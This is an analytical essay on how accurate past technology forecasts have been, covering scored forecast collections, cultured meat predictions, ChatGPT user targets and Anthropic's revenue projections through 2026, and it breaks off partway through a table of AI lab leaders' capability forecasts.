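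The roboticist Rodney Brooks was more careful and published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018. He expected no driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points in a major American city before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024. Riders sometimes have to walk a short way to the car, so a strict reader could still defend the prediction, but most people would say it was at least seven years too late. The wait was six and a half years instead of the predicted 14 or more, a slip ratio of no more than 0.46. A "not before" prediction can be wrong only by being too late. Brooks correctly predicted that driverless taxis would not reach ten major American cities before 2025; Waymo passed ten in 2026.

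## Collections of old forecasts, scored

Rodney Brooks published a dated list of predictions so that readers could check it later. Several researchers have gathered dozens or hundreds of other people's old forecasts, including the dull ones, and compared each with what happened. This gives a success rate, which a few stories about telephones and robotaxis can't provide. But outside experts made most of these forecasts, and most are about whether a technology would exist by some date, not how many people would use it.

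### How many came true

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) checked predictions that Americans made about technology in those years and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. General technical expertise helped forecasters slightly at best, and expertise in the field they were predicting did not help at all. Predictions that things would stay the same were as accurate as predictions of change. Forecasters were less accurate about a technology's effects than about the technology itself.

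If expertise hardly matters, an inventor's inside knowledge may improve forecasts less than it appears to. Wise's result doesn't settle that, because many experts aren't selling an invention. The scoring was also lenient, because a prediction "in process of fulfilment" had no deadline. One from 1900 that was still coming true in 1976 counted as a success.

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's hundred forecasts of innovations by the year 2000 fared about as well overall, but results varied widely by field. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight people from industry and universities to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, and counted it as a success if its average rating was "Okay" or better. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications succeeded, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields, which included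 aerospace, health and materials. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, lists the highest-rated forecasts, which include the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were rated near the bottom.

Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so a forecaster only had to extend the trend. The same method would have worked for solar panels, but it failed badly for nuclear reactors.

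The panel disagreed most about vague entries, such as new techniques for keeping fit. It rated only the hundred innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought likely, not another 25 they listed as less likely but important. If most of those 25 had also come true, that would have suggested that Kahn and Wiener expected too little.

Military forecasters of the 1990s did much better, at least by the standard used in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, took 81 statements about ground warfare, nearly all with a 2020 horizon, from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, an Army study and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored them from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Statements about technologies for gathering and handling information averaged 0.87, while those about physical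 technologies, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. Of the 38 information statements, 36 scored at least 0.5, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large.

A statement counted as true if anyone in the world had tested a complete system, put one on sale or used one experimentally. Kott and Perconti chose this test because armies often wait for a war before they buy a new weapon in large numbers. The test makes the score nearly useless for judging how widely a technology spread. AT&T put the Picturephone on the market in 1970, so a forecast of video telephones by that year would have counted as true even though hardly anyone rented one. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible, if research succeeds" became a flat prediction.

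Judging forecasts by sales gives a far lower score. In 2001, and every year from 2003, MIT's magazine Technology Review consulted leading researchers and named ten technologies that it said would soon have "a profound impact on the economy". In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) looked up how large the markets for the 40 picks from 2001 to 2005 had become, mostly by 2015. Seven picks, such as "enviromatics", were too vague to have a measurable market. Of the other 33, only four had sales above $10 billion: data mining, smart power grids, biometrics and distributed storage. Fourteen had sales below $100 million.

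Those figures depend on the labels used and the year of measurement. Funk searched for "big data" instead of "data mining", a generous substitution that gave the magazine its biggest success. Natural language processing, a pick from 2001, had sales of between $1 billion and $5 billion, which Funk counted as a modest result, but seven years later the field produced ChatGPT.

The consultancy Tauri Group, later called Bryce Space and Technology, scored forecasts by whether the predicted event happened on time. It first scored about 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department, a project that led to *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). *BryceTech forecasting retrospective analysis and what it says about predicting technology* (New Space Economy, 2026) reports that in 2012 the firm drew 2,279 forecasts from 300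 documents and managed to check 1,055 of them. A forecast succeeded if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast's time span, or three years for a ten-year forecast. Kott and Perconti report that, by this test, Fye and colleagues found that 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones.

Open Philanthropy then paid for another study, this time of forecasts looking ten or more years ahead. Mullins (2018, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*) checked 435 of them from 16 reports on subjects ranging from population to energy. Of the 128 forecasts about technology, 37% succeeded. Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead did about as well as those for ten, which casts some doubt on the steep drop in accuracy over longer periods in the earlier work.

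| Collection | Forecasters | Test | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | Americans, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way | Under half |
| Albright | Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | Panel rated it good and timely | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Many published sources | Event within 30% of the time span | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins, technology only | Long-range reports, mostly 1964 to 1990 | Event within 30% of the time span | 37% |
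| Kott and Perconti | Five military sources, 1990s | A complete system exists | Average score of 76% |
| Funk | Technology Review, 2001–2005 | Sales above $10 billion | 4 of 33 |

The forecasters in the table may differ in skill much less than their scores suggest, because the tests differ so much. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) thought that these collections, including the one he had commissioned from Mullins, teach little. Few forecasters gave probabilities, so nobody can tell whether getting half right was good or bad. Nobody had checked how easy the forecasts were by asking ordinary people the same questions at the time or by extending a simple trend. Many forecasts were also vague. In 1964, experts predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that this came true in different decades depending on whether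 "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

Forecasts about computing seem to be more accurate than others, even when accuracy is tested in different ways. Albright found this in forecasts from 1967, and Kott and Perconti found it in forecasts from the 1990s. Fye and colleagues found the same for computers and robots, though they couldn't explain it from their data. This finding doesn't show whether the errors tended to be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

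### Early or late

Fye and colleagues tested for bias and found that forecasters overestimated how long an event would take about as often as they underestimated it. Mullins got the same result for long-range forecasts. Taken at face value, this is the best evidence in any of the collections that technology forecasts are scattered rather than biased.

A forecast's timing error can be measured only if the predicted event has happened. In the sample of 423 forecasts that Mullins used for statistical tests, only 236 had come true at any date. The other 187 are left out of the timing comparison, even though a technology that was forecast to arrive by 1990 and still doesn't exist is a clear case of excess optimism. Suppose half of the 236 events came earlier than forecast and half came later, and only half of the 187 other forecasts were too optimistic. Forecasts that were too optimistic would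 then outnumber those that were too pessimistic by about 212 to 118. The real ratio is unknown because many of the 187 were about populations or economies, where a failed forecast isn't always too optimistic.

The problem is easiest to see in a 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It was a Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and see the earlier answers between rounds. Mullins checked 61 of its forecasts, and 11 succeeded. The timing figures cover 58 expert forecasts, almost all of them from this survey. Nineteen had come true, on average six years sooner than the experts expected, so the experts look pessimistic on those. They look optimistic on the other 39, which had still not come true more than fifty years after the survey.

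Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while methods based on numerical trends were best at predicting when. That would fit Sergey Brin, who correctly predicted that ordinary people would ride in self-driving cars but got the year wrong. But in Mullins's sample, only a third of the expert forecasts had come true, whether on time or not, compared with two thirds of those based on numerical trends. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from the RAND survey, so the gap may reflect RAND's choice of questions more than a weakness of experts.

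TechCast is one of the few of these projects that ask about diffusion directly. It asks experts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Kott and Perconti give its errors on forecasts ten years ahead as three years in one direction and one in the other. Those errors would be remarkably small, but TechCast reported them itself, and it seems to have relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30%.

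Collections of forecasts also miss technologies that nobody predicted. These are undershoots, but there is no prediction to score. Funk found eight technologies that Technology Review had never picked and that each had sales of more than $10 billion in 2015, including smartphones ($400 billion) and cloud computing ($175 billion). The magazine's only pick related to mobile phones from 2001 to 2005 was "cell-phone viruses". Its editors overestimated most of the technologies they chose, but they also underestimated several they left out.

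Funk blames the magazine's reliance on university scientists, who think in terms of research fields such as glycomics rather than products such as tablets. That explanation is reasonable, but Funk had an advantage over the editors because he found the eight missed technologies in the business press after they had succeeded, while the editors could choose only ten a year.

### Insiders and other experts

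Some Delphi surveys ask respondents where they work and how much they know about each topic, so researchers can compare insiders with everyone else. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, did this for a German survey from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998. The more respondents said they knew about a topic, the more optimistic they were. Among self-rated top experts, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or government, especially about whether an innovation would become a reality and whether it could lead to economic leadership. The gap in optimism between top experts and others was wider for the least pioneering innovations, and for organisational ones, than for daring new technology.

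Tichy calls this an optimism bias and attributes it to the experts' involvement and to their underestimating how hard it is to realise a technology and get it adopted. But comparing opinions with each other can't show who was wrong. Suppose people in business expect a new battery by 2005 and academics expect it by 2012. If it arrives in 2006, the people in business were a year too optimistic and the academics six years too pessimistic. If it arrives in 2020, both groups were too optimistic, but Tichy's result would be the same.

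To settle the matter, someone would have to find out when each German and Austrian statement came true and score the business respondents separately. If the experts as a whole were too optimistic, the business respondents were probably the least accurate.

In 2001, structured panels of medical specialists estimated the chance that various innovations for Alzheimer's and heart disease would be in widespread clinical use within twenty years. Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, asked new panels to grade these forecasts in 2017. The graders judged 15 of 17 predictions to be close to correct or at least in the right direction. They also named three innovations that the original panels had missed.

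The Alzheimer's panel gave each of its five innovations at most a 40% chance, and by 2017 none looked likely to arrive on time. Most published predictions from around 2000 were too vague to score, and the few firm ones were more hopeful than the panel. In one article, treatments were "just over the horizon", and a prominent researcher told the press that doctors would soon have several drugs to slow the disease.

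The panel's good marks need some discounting because some of the graders had sat on the original panels. The rules also treated a low-probability forecast as close to correct if the innovation had not happened but scientists were still working on it. Even so, the heart panel clearly failed on one forecast, giving a 100% chance that magnetic resonance scans would replace catheters for imaging the heart's arteries, which they didn't. Still, the Alzheimer's forecasts suggest that the setting matters, since specialists who were asked privately for a percentage gave sober answers while colleagues were publicly announcing that cures were imminent.

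### Cultured meat

Dullaghan's *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* collects 273 public predictions about cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells in tanks. Creators made most of these predictions. 186 of them are from a compilation by the magazine Mother Jones, and came mainly from cultured meat companies, with some from researchers.

On 19 December 2020, a restaurant in a private members' club in Singapore began selling chicken nuggets that were about 70% cultured meat. The American company Eat Just made the nuggets and sold them at a loss. By October 2021, the club had stopped serving them because of production delays.

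By January 2022, 90 of the predictions about when cultured meat would go on sale had come due. Ten were right and 80 were wrong. All 80 were too optimistic, but a forecast of the form "on sale by 2020" can only be wrong in that direction. The number of failures is more informative. If the companies had named dates they had an even chance of meeting, about 45 predictions should have come true. If the predictions were also independent, chance alone would almost never produce as few as ten successes.

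A few of the successful predictions were also easy to get right. In Dullaghan's original count, nine out of 65 predictions had come true. Three of the nine said only that a product would not arrive before a certain date. For example, the Israeli company Aleph Farms said in December 2018 that its product was at least two years away. A fourth was Eat Just's announcement, in the week of the Singapore launch, that it was about to sell a nugget. Without these four, five out of 61 predictions came true, or 8%.

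The 8% may not be the creators' true success rate, for two reasons. First, the forecasts aren't independent, because many of them depended on a single event. If a company had sold a nugget in 2017, many failures would have become successes together. Second, forecasts with short deadlines come due first. The January 2022 count included a company that said "within two years" in 2018 but not one that said "by 2030", so it over-represents the boldest forecasters. In the original tally, 113 predictions about sales were still open, and all but 18 of them were for no more than five years ahead, so an updated count would now be much fairer.

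Measuring the delay gives a milder picture than counting failures. Some of these predictions had lower slip ratios than any of the self-driving companies' forecasts:

| Prediction | Promised wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Kosnik, a scientist, June 2006: a processed meat product | 5.0 | 14.5 | 2.9 |
| Jason Matheny of the charity New Harvest, August 2009: burgers, sausages or nuggets | 10.0 | 11.3 | 1.1 |
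| Memphis Meats, January 2016: its own first products | 5.0 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Eat Just, then called Just, February 2018: its own first product | 0.9 | 2.8 | About 3 |

For Kosnik and Matheny, the actual wait ends with the Singapore sale. Kosnik had made his forecast conditional on funding and aggressive research. Matheny's forecast counts as a failure, but it was only sixteen months off over a decade, which is better than most of the long-range forecasts in Mullins's sample. The pandemic may have delayed some companies whose deadlines fell in 2020 or 2021, but it doesn't explain why Just missed its deadlines at the end of 2018 and 2019.

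These ratios overstate the industry's accuracy because they test only whether a product was sold at all. A prediction that cultured meat would be on the market counted as correct once one club sold a few nuggets, much as Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct if a single working system existed. Forecasts of price and quantity have done worse. In March 2018 Memphis Meats hoped to match ordinary grocery prices, at $3 to $4 a pound, by 2021. In 2017 Mark Post, a co-founder of the Dutch company Mosa Meat, expected most companies to have small, fairly expensive products on sale by 2020 or 2021, but only Eat Just did. He expected prices acceptable to the broader public between 2023 and 2025. Dullaghan's collection includes forecasts of when cultured meat would cost the same as conventional meat. All three that had come due were wrong, and most of the other 25 named years between 2024 and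 2031.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, were more cautious. Their estimates in 2021 implied that a product with at least 20% cultured meat would sell for $3 per 100 grams or less at some point between 2022 and 2027. That is about $13.60 a pound, roughly four times Memphis Meats' target, and the product could be up to 80% plant protein.

American regulators cleared cultured chicken from Memphis Meats, by then renamed Upside Foods, and from Eat Just in June 2023. Each company began selling it at a single restaurant. Florida and Alabama banned the sale of cultured meat in 2024, and other states followed. Australia approved a cultured quail in 2025. At the start of 2026 cultured meat was still a novelty that few people had tasted, so forecasts of cheap burgers in ordinary supermarkets by the early 2020s were much further off than the delay to the first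 nugget suggests. Whether those forecasts overestimated how widely cultured meat would spread or were only much too early depends on whether the price ever falls.

### Which collections are about creators

The cultured meat predictions are the only ones that came mainly from creators and have been scored against outcomes. They support the view that creators promise too much too soon, but they cover one product, and companies made them in public while looking for investors. Tichy's business respondents are close to being creators, but nobody has checked the optimism they showed in that study against outcomes. Funk's picks came from editors who had consulted the researchers developing the technologies, so they reflect creators' hopes indirectly. Wise, Albright, and Kott and Perconti mostly provide evidence about experts in general.

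Two of the 16 reports in Mullins's sample came from a technology creator, NASA, which develops much of the space technology it was forecasting. In one report 19 of 28 forecasts succeeded, and in the other 15 of 37. Together, 52% of NASA's forecasts succeeded, compared with 32% of the others in the sample. NASA had some control over the outcomes, since it could build what it had predicted, and one of its reports relied on numerical trends, the most successful method among those with a reasonable number of forecasts. Still, these were planning documents from an agency with a direct stake in the technology, and they were more accurate than most of the outsiders' reports.

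The programmer Dan Luu reached a similar view about individuals. In Luu's *Futurist predictions*, the professional futurist Patrick Dixon gets 10% of his predictions right. Luu still rates Dixon above the other futurists on the big picture, but well below people who worked in the industry, including Bill Gates. Gates and the cultured meat companies both had products to sell. Gates may have forecast better because his subject was computers, where Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found that forecasters of every kind do best.

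## How many people would use ChatGPT and Claude

Forecasts about computing have the best record in the scored collections, but OpenAI's staff badly underestimated how many people would use ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022 as a research preview, so quietly that many employees did not notice. Some of those who knew bet on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to an article in The Atlantic that Willison (2023) quotes. ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

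Karen Hao, who co-wrote that article, gives a slightly different account in her 2025 book *Empire of AI*. There the bets are on how many people would try ChatGPT by the end of the weekend, and they range from a few thousand to tens of thousands. The 100,000 is instead the number of users OpenAI prepared its servers for, to be safe. The deadlines in the two accounts hardly differ, because ChatGPT came out on a Wednesday and had about a million users soon after the weekend. The highest guess in the article was too low by a factor of ten, a log error of −1. All the guesses in the book were lower than that, and a guess of 30,000 would have a log error of −1.5.

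The employees had no customers or investors to impress, so their guesses in the office bet are better evidence of what they believed than a press release would be. However, people put less thought into an office bet than into a business plan, and they remember this one because ChatGPT became famous.

OpenAI's staff may have guessed low because they were used to the technology. Willison (2025) collects several of their later comments. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that none of them had been "that enamored by" the chatbot, which OpenAI had shelved that autumn until more specialised products failed to catch on inside the company. Sandhini Agarwal, another employee, said that people who work on the models all day forget how surprising they can be to everyone else. Julius Molnar of Bell Labs had made the opposite mistake with the Picturephone, taking his colleagues' enthusiasm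 as a sign that the public would share it. ChatGPT also faced none of the Picturephone's obstacles, because it was free, ran on computers and phones that people already owned, and was useful to someone who knew no other users.

### OpenAI's billion users

By 2025 OpenAI was expecting slightly too much. Its target was for a billion people to be using ChatGPT at least once a week by the end of the year. *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026) reports that ChatGPT passed 800 million weekly users in October 2025 but did not reach 900 million until February 2026. The log error at the deadline was therefore between +0.05 and +0.10. In late July 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that ChatGPT was about to reach a billion, seven months late. It is unclear when OpenAI set the target, but if it did so a year ahead, the slip ratio is about 1.6, the same as for Sergey Brin's forecast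 about self-driving cars.

Growth then picked up. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in late September, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). If OpenAI counted the same way each time, ChatGPT gained as many users in those two months as in the previous nine. Someone who fitted an S-curve in the spring could easily have concluded that ChatGPT was levelling off at about a billion users.

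OpenAI aimed for $13 billion in revenue in 2025, and its leaked accounts show $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. But it missed several monthly sales targets in early 2026, as its rival Anthropic gained ground among programmers and businesses. The Wall Street Journal reported this in April, along with the missed user target, citing unnamed people (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026)).

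The Journal also reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told other leaders that the company might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue grew too slowly. Friar and the chief executive, Sam Altman, replied in a joint statement that this was "ridiculous" and that they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can", according to The Standard. In the quoted remarks, they denied disagreeing about computing power but did not address the missed targets. The Information's report in July confirmed that OpenAI had missed its target for users.

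The sales misses may have made little difference to revenue for the whole year. OpenAI was reportedly budgeting for 2026 revenue of about 2.2 times the 2025 figure, or roughly $29 billion. Its run rate, which is recent revenue (usually the latest month's) scaled up to a year, was around $24 billion in April. In September the company said it was on track to exceed $40 billion. If the run rate grows steadily from $24 billion in April to $40 billion in December, revenue for the year will be about $29 billion, in line with the budget.

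### Anthropic's projections

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. It sells its Claude models mainly to businesses, and its known forecasts are for revenue rather than users. Most come from figures it gave investors that reporters later obtained. In mid-2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's "base case" for that year was $2 billion and its "optimistic case" was $4 billion. In January 2026 The Information reported that Anthropic expected up to $18 billion for 2026, 20% more than it had projected the summer before, and $55 billion for 2027.

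Revenue in 2026 was far higher than these figures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale that its revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17 billion in the third. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives a total of $33.2 billion for the first nine months. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about $50 billion.

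| Forecast | When | Outcome | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 revenue of $2 billion (base case) | About the start of 2025 | $4.6 billion | −0.36 |
| 2025 revenue of $4 billion (optimistic case) | About the start of 2025 | $4.6 billion | −0.06 |
| 2026 revenue of about $15 billion | Summer 2025 | About $50 billion or more | −0.52 or lower |
| 2026 revenue of up to $18 billion | January 2026 | About $50 billion or more | −0.45 or lower |
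| Second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion | By June 2026 | $11.6 billion | −0.03 |
| Run rate above $50 billion at the end of July | By June 2026 | $65 billion | −0.11 |

The last two forecasts, from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, were easier because they looked only a month or two ahead. All six forecasts were too low, but they are far from independent, since a single surge in demand accounts for most of the errors in 2026.

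The January forecast of $18 billion in revenue for 2026 is the most striking because Anthropic already had a run rate of about $9 billion. To meet the forecast, its run rate had to average only twice that level over the year. Anthropic was telling investors to expect a sharp slowdown after two years of roughly tenfold growth. It may well have believed this, but a company preparing to sell shares also has a reason to give investors figures it can beat. By the end of 2026, its annual revenue could be close to the $55 billion it had projected for 2027.

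### Planning for tenfold growth

In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a conference that the company had planned for "a world of 10x growth per year" and had seen 80x. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, dropped an important word from the headline. The 80 was an annualised rate, meaning the growth Anthropic would have in a year if it repeated the first quarter's growth four times. Growth over the quarter itself is the fourth root:

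80^(1/4) ≈ 3.0 and 10^(1/4) ≈ 1.8

Anthropic had therefore planned for revenue to grow 1.8-fold in three months, and it grew about threefold. The plan was too low by a factor of 1.7, a log error of −0.23. VentureBeat's statement that growth outstripped Anthropic's forecasts "by a factor of eight" compares the two annualised rates. Starting from $9 billion, the plan implied a run rate of about $16 billion at the end of March, and the actual growth implied about $27 billion. VentureBeat's own figures fit the smaller error, because $27 billion falls between the $19 billion it gives for March and the $30 billion it gives for April.

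Amodei was probably talking about run rates, because first-quarter revenue was only 2.3 times the previous quarter's. Quarterly totals lag behind run rates when sales are rising fast.

Anthropic's growth has since dropped below the planned pace. Revenue rose 144% in the second quarter but 47% in the third, a rate that would multiply revenue by about 4.6 in a year. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, and Anthropic has also been short of computing power. It expects its growth rate to keep falling over time. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects growth to recover in the fourth quarter.

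The slowdown makes Anthropic's plan for tenfold growth look much better than it did in May. Sacra estimates that the company's run rate reached $80 billion at the end of October, up from $65 billion three months earlier. At that growth rate, it would end the year at about $92 billion, ten times where it started. If so, Anthropic was nearly right about the year as a whole and was wrong in the spring only about when the growth would happen.

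It is less clear how firmly Anthropic held the plan for tenfold growth. In January it told investors it expected revenue to roughly quadruple. In February Amodei said the computing power it had bought would not be enough for tenfold growth. He made the claim about planning for tenfold growth in May, while explaining to customers why the service was struggling, and a higher plan made the shortage of computing power easier to excuse.

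### Gross and net revenue

OpenAI disputes how Anthropic counts its revenue. When a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue (gross revenue) and the provider's share as a cost. For some of its sales through partners, OpenAI records only the part it keeps (net revenue). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) quotes an accounting professor who says two companies with the same business can count revenue differently, depending on who controls the relationship with the customer.

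In April, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic's $30 billion run rate was overstated by about $8 billion, or 27%, according to Gizmodo. Someone familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that subtracting the cloud providers' share would lower the figure by only 6 to 10%. The prospectus makes the lower range easier to believe. Sales through cloud marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to FutureSearch's *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026). If the proportion was similar in April, the cloud providers would have to keep more than half of what those customers paid for OpenAI's figure to be right. A reduction of 6 to 10% would mean they kept between an eighth and a fifth.

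The dispute makes little difference to how Anthropic's forecasts are scored. Even if net accounting cut the company's revenue by 40%, it would still have had nearly $20 billion in revenue in nine months, more than its highest projection for the full year. The projections were probably gross figures too, so the fair comparison would be with gross revenue.

### Why Amodei did not bet on his own forecast

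Amodei had explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February why Anthropic would not buy enough computing power for its most optimistic forecast. Its annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. At that pace it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. But data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so Anthropic would have to commit to the spending long before it knew whether the customers would come.

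Amodei said that if Anthropic ordered $1 trillion of computing power a year and revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. The shortfall could easily be much larger. Revenue would be $250 billion if it grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, and $100 billion if tenfold growth started a year late. If Anthropic ordered too little, it would lose sales but survive. He therefore chose an amount that would cover strong growth but not another two years of tenfold growth, even though he said "a part of my brain wonders" whether the trend would continue.

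When ordering too much could destroy a company and ordering too little would only lose it sales, it makes sense to plan for less demand than its managers expect. A creator's spending is usually better evidence of its beliefs than its announcements are, but while a very large order shows high expectations, a cautious one may show only that the creator could not have survived overestimating demand.

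Amodei concluded from this that AI companies make money when they have underestimated demand and lose it when they have overestimated. In his simplified example, a company spends $100 billion a year on computing power. It uses half of that power for research and half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, so its profit is $50 billion. If customers wanted only half as much, revenue would fall to $75 billion and the company would lose $25 billion, although it would have more computing power left for research.

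Anthropic's results in 2026 fit only part of this. In the second quarter, after demand had far exceeded its plans, it made its first operating profit, $974 million. But it also had to limit customers' use of Claude, and in May it rented all of Elon Musk's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. In the third quarter it spent about $5 billion on short-term computing power and made an operating loss of $567 million. It would have made a profit without about $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Even so, its adjusted profit margin fell from 19% to 15%, mainly because the short-term computing power cost significantly more than its long-term contracts.

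Anthropic has now made much larger bets on future demand. Its commitments total about $895 billion, half of which is due before 2031. That half averages about $105 billion a year, or one and a half times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) warns that margins will come under heavy pressure if demand slows.

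### Epoch AI's extrapolation

The research group Epoch AI forecast faster growth than either company expected, because it assumed that past growth would continue. It fitted an exponential curve to each company's revenue run rate from the point where it first passed $1 billion. OpenAI's run rate had been growing 3.4 times a year and Anthropic's ten times, or seven times using only data since July 2025. For 2026, OpenAI itself expected growth of about 2.2 times and Anthropic expected at most four times.

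The outsiders' simple trend was much closer for Anthropic. The table starts from a run rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025 and compares each growth rate with Sacra's estimate of $80 billion ten months later. This tests Anthropic's projection only roughly, because the projection was for the year's revenue rather than its run rate.

| Growth in 2026 | Implied run rate, end of October | Log error |
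|---|---|---|
| Four times (Anthropic's upper projection) | $29 billion | −0.45 |
| Seven times (Epoch AI, data since July 2025) | $46 billion | −0.24 |
| Ten times (Epoch AI, all data) | $61 billion | −0.12 |

The trend was slightly too high for OpenAI. Its annualized revenue passed $10 billion in mid-2025, so growth of 3.4 times a year implied $25 billion to $28 billion by April 2026. The reported figure was about $24 billion.

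Epoch AI also estimated when Anthropic's revenue would overtake OpenAI's, with a central estimate of August 2026 and a 90% range from February 2026 to April 2027. It happened by April, according to the companies' own figures. Using OpenAI's lower estimate of Anthropic's revenue, it had happened by May, when Anthropic reported a run rate of $47 billion. A few months earlier, Amodei had said that Anthropic passing OpenAI in revenue within a year was perhaps the most likely outcome, according to Fortune (2026). He was more willing to make that prediction than to give investors a revenue figure that implied it.

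Epoch AI warned that growth this fast often slows as companies get bigger, and that its ranges reflected only noise in the data. The warning was sensible, because in 1975 the same method would have overestimated nuclear power by even more than the official forecasts did, although at times it would have been too low for solar panels. FutureSearch, another outside forecaster, changed its central forecast for Anthropic's run rate in May 2027 from $93 billion in June to $140 billion in late August, $112 billion in mid-October and $128 billion in November.

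It is too early to judge Amodei's longer forecast. He said in the February interview that he found it hard to imagine AI not bringing in trillions of dollars of revenue before 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI now have a combined run rate of roughly $120 billion, which would have to multiply by about 2.4 every year to reach $2 trillion by the end of 2029. Anthropic has grown much faster than that so far, but its pace between July and October was close to it.

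### What users and revenue leave out

The number of weekly users is the more direct measure of diffusion, but someone who asks one question a week counts the same as someone who works with ChatGPT all day. One person can also have several accounts. The definitions also vary. OpenAI announced in July that it had more than a billion active users, but that figure covered all its products, including its tools for programmers, according to The Yeshiva World's *OpenAI Says Its Products Now Reach More Than 1 Billion Active Users*. The target it missed was for weekly users of ChatGPT alone.

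Revenue reflects heavy use better but is a much weaker guide to how many people are involved. About 11,900 customers, each spending at least $100,000 a year, brought in 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September, and some 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest. Revenue also depends on price, so a price cut can reduce it while use grows. Some of it may not last, because Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its rules, and it is cutting them off.

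ChatGPT has far more users than Claude has customers, yet Anthropic has more revenue than OpenAI. Most of Anthropic's growth has come from existing customers spending more. Its net revenue retention is about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend, as a group, about nine times as much as they did then. The company's total quarterly revenue has grown twelvefold. A forecaster who correctly predicted the number of Claude's customers could still have put Anthropic's revenue several times too low.

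## What AI lab leaders said their models would be able to do

Revenue and user numbers measure deployment, or how much people use a system. The heads of AI companies also forecast capability, or what a system can do in a test. Some of these forecasts were far too optimistic, such as Elon Musk's 2020 claim that AI would be "vastly smarter" than humans within five years. Others were too modest, such as OpenAI's November 2025 forecast that AI would make "very small discoveries" in 2026. By October of that year, its models had proved a conjecture posed in 1991.

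### Eleven forecasts

The forecasts below come from companies that train the largest AI models, or from the people who ran those companies or their AI divisions. They are about what AI would be able to do, not about users, revenue or jobs. Each was for a date before the end of 2026, or for a period that began before then.

Seven of the eleven forecasts are in a list by jessicata, who reviews AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong. No other forecast on that list qualifies. The remaining four are one by Musk from 2020, two more by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and a goal that Sam Altman announced for OpenAI. Musk's forecast appears in Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026).

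| Who and when | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter" than humans in under five years | July 2025 | No such system | Miss |
| Amodei, August 2023 | A model that seems like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation, in two or three years | August 2026 | Chatbots manage this in text | Hit |
| Musk, March 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | No such system | Miss |
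| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | About half at Anthropic a month after the deadline | Miss |
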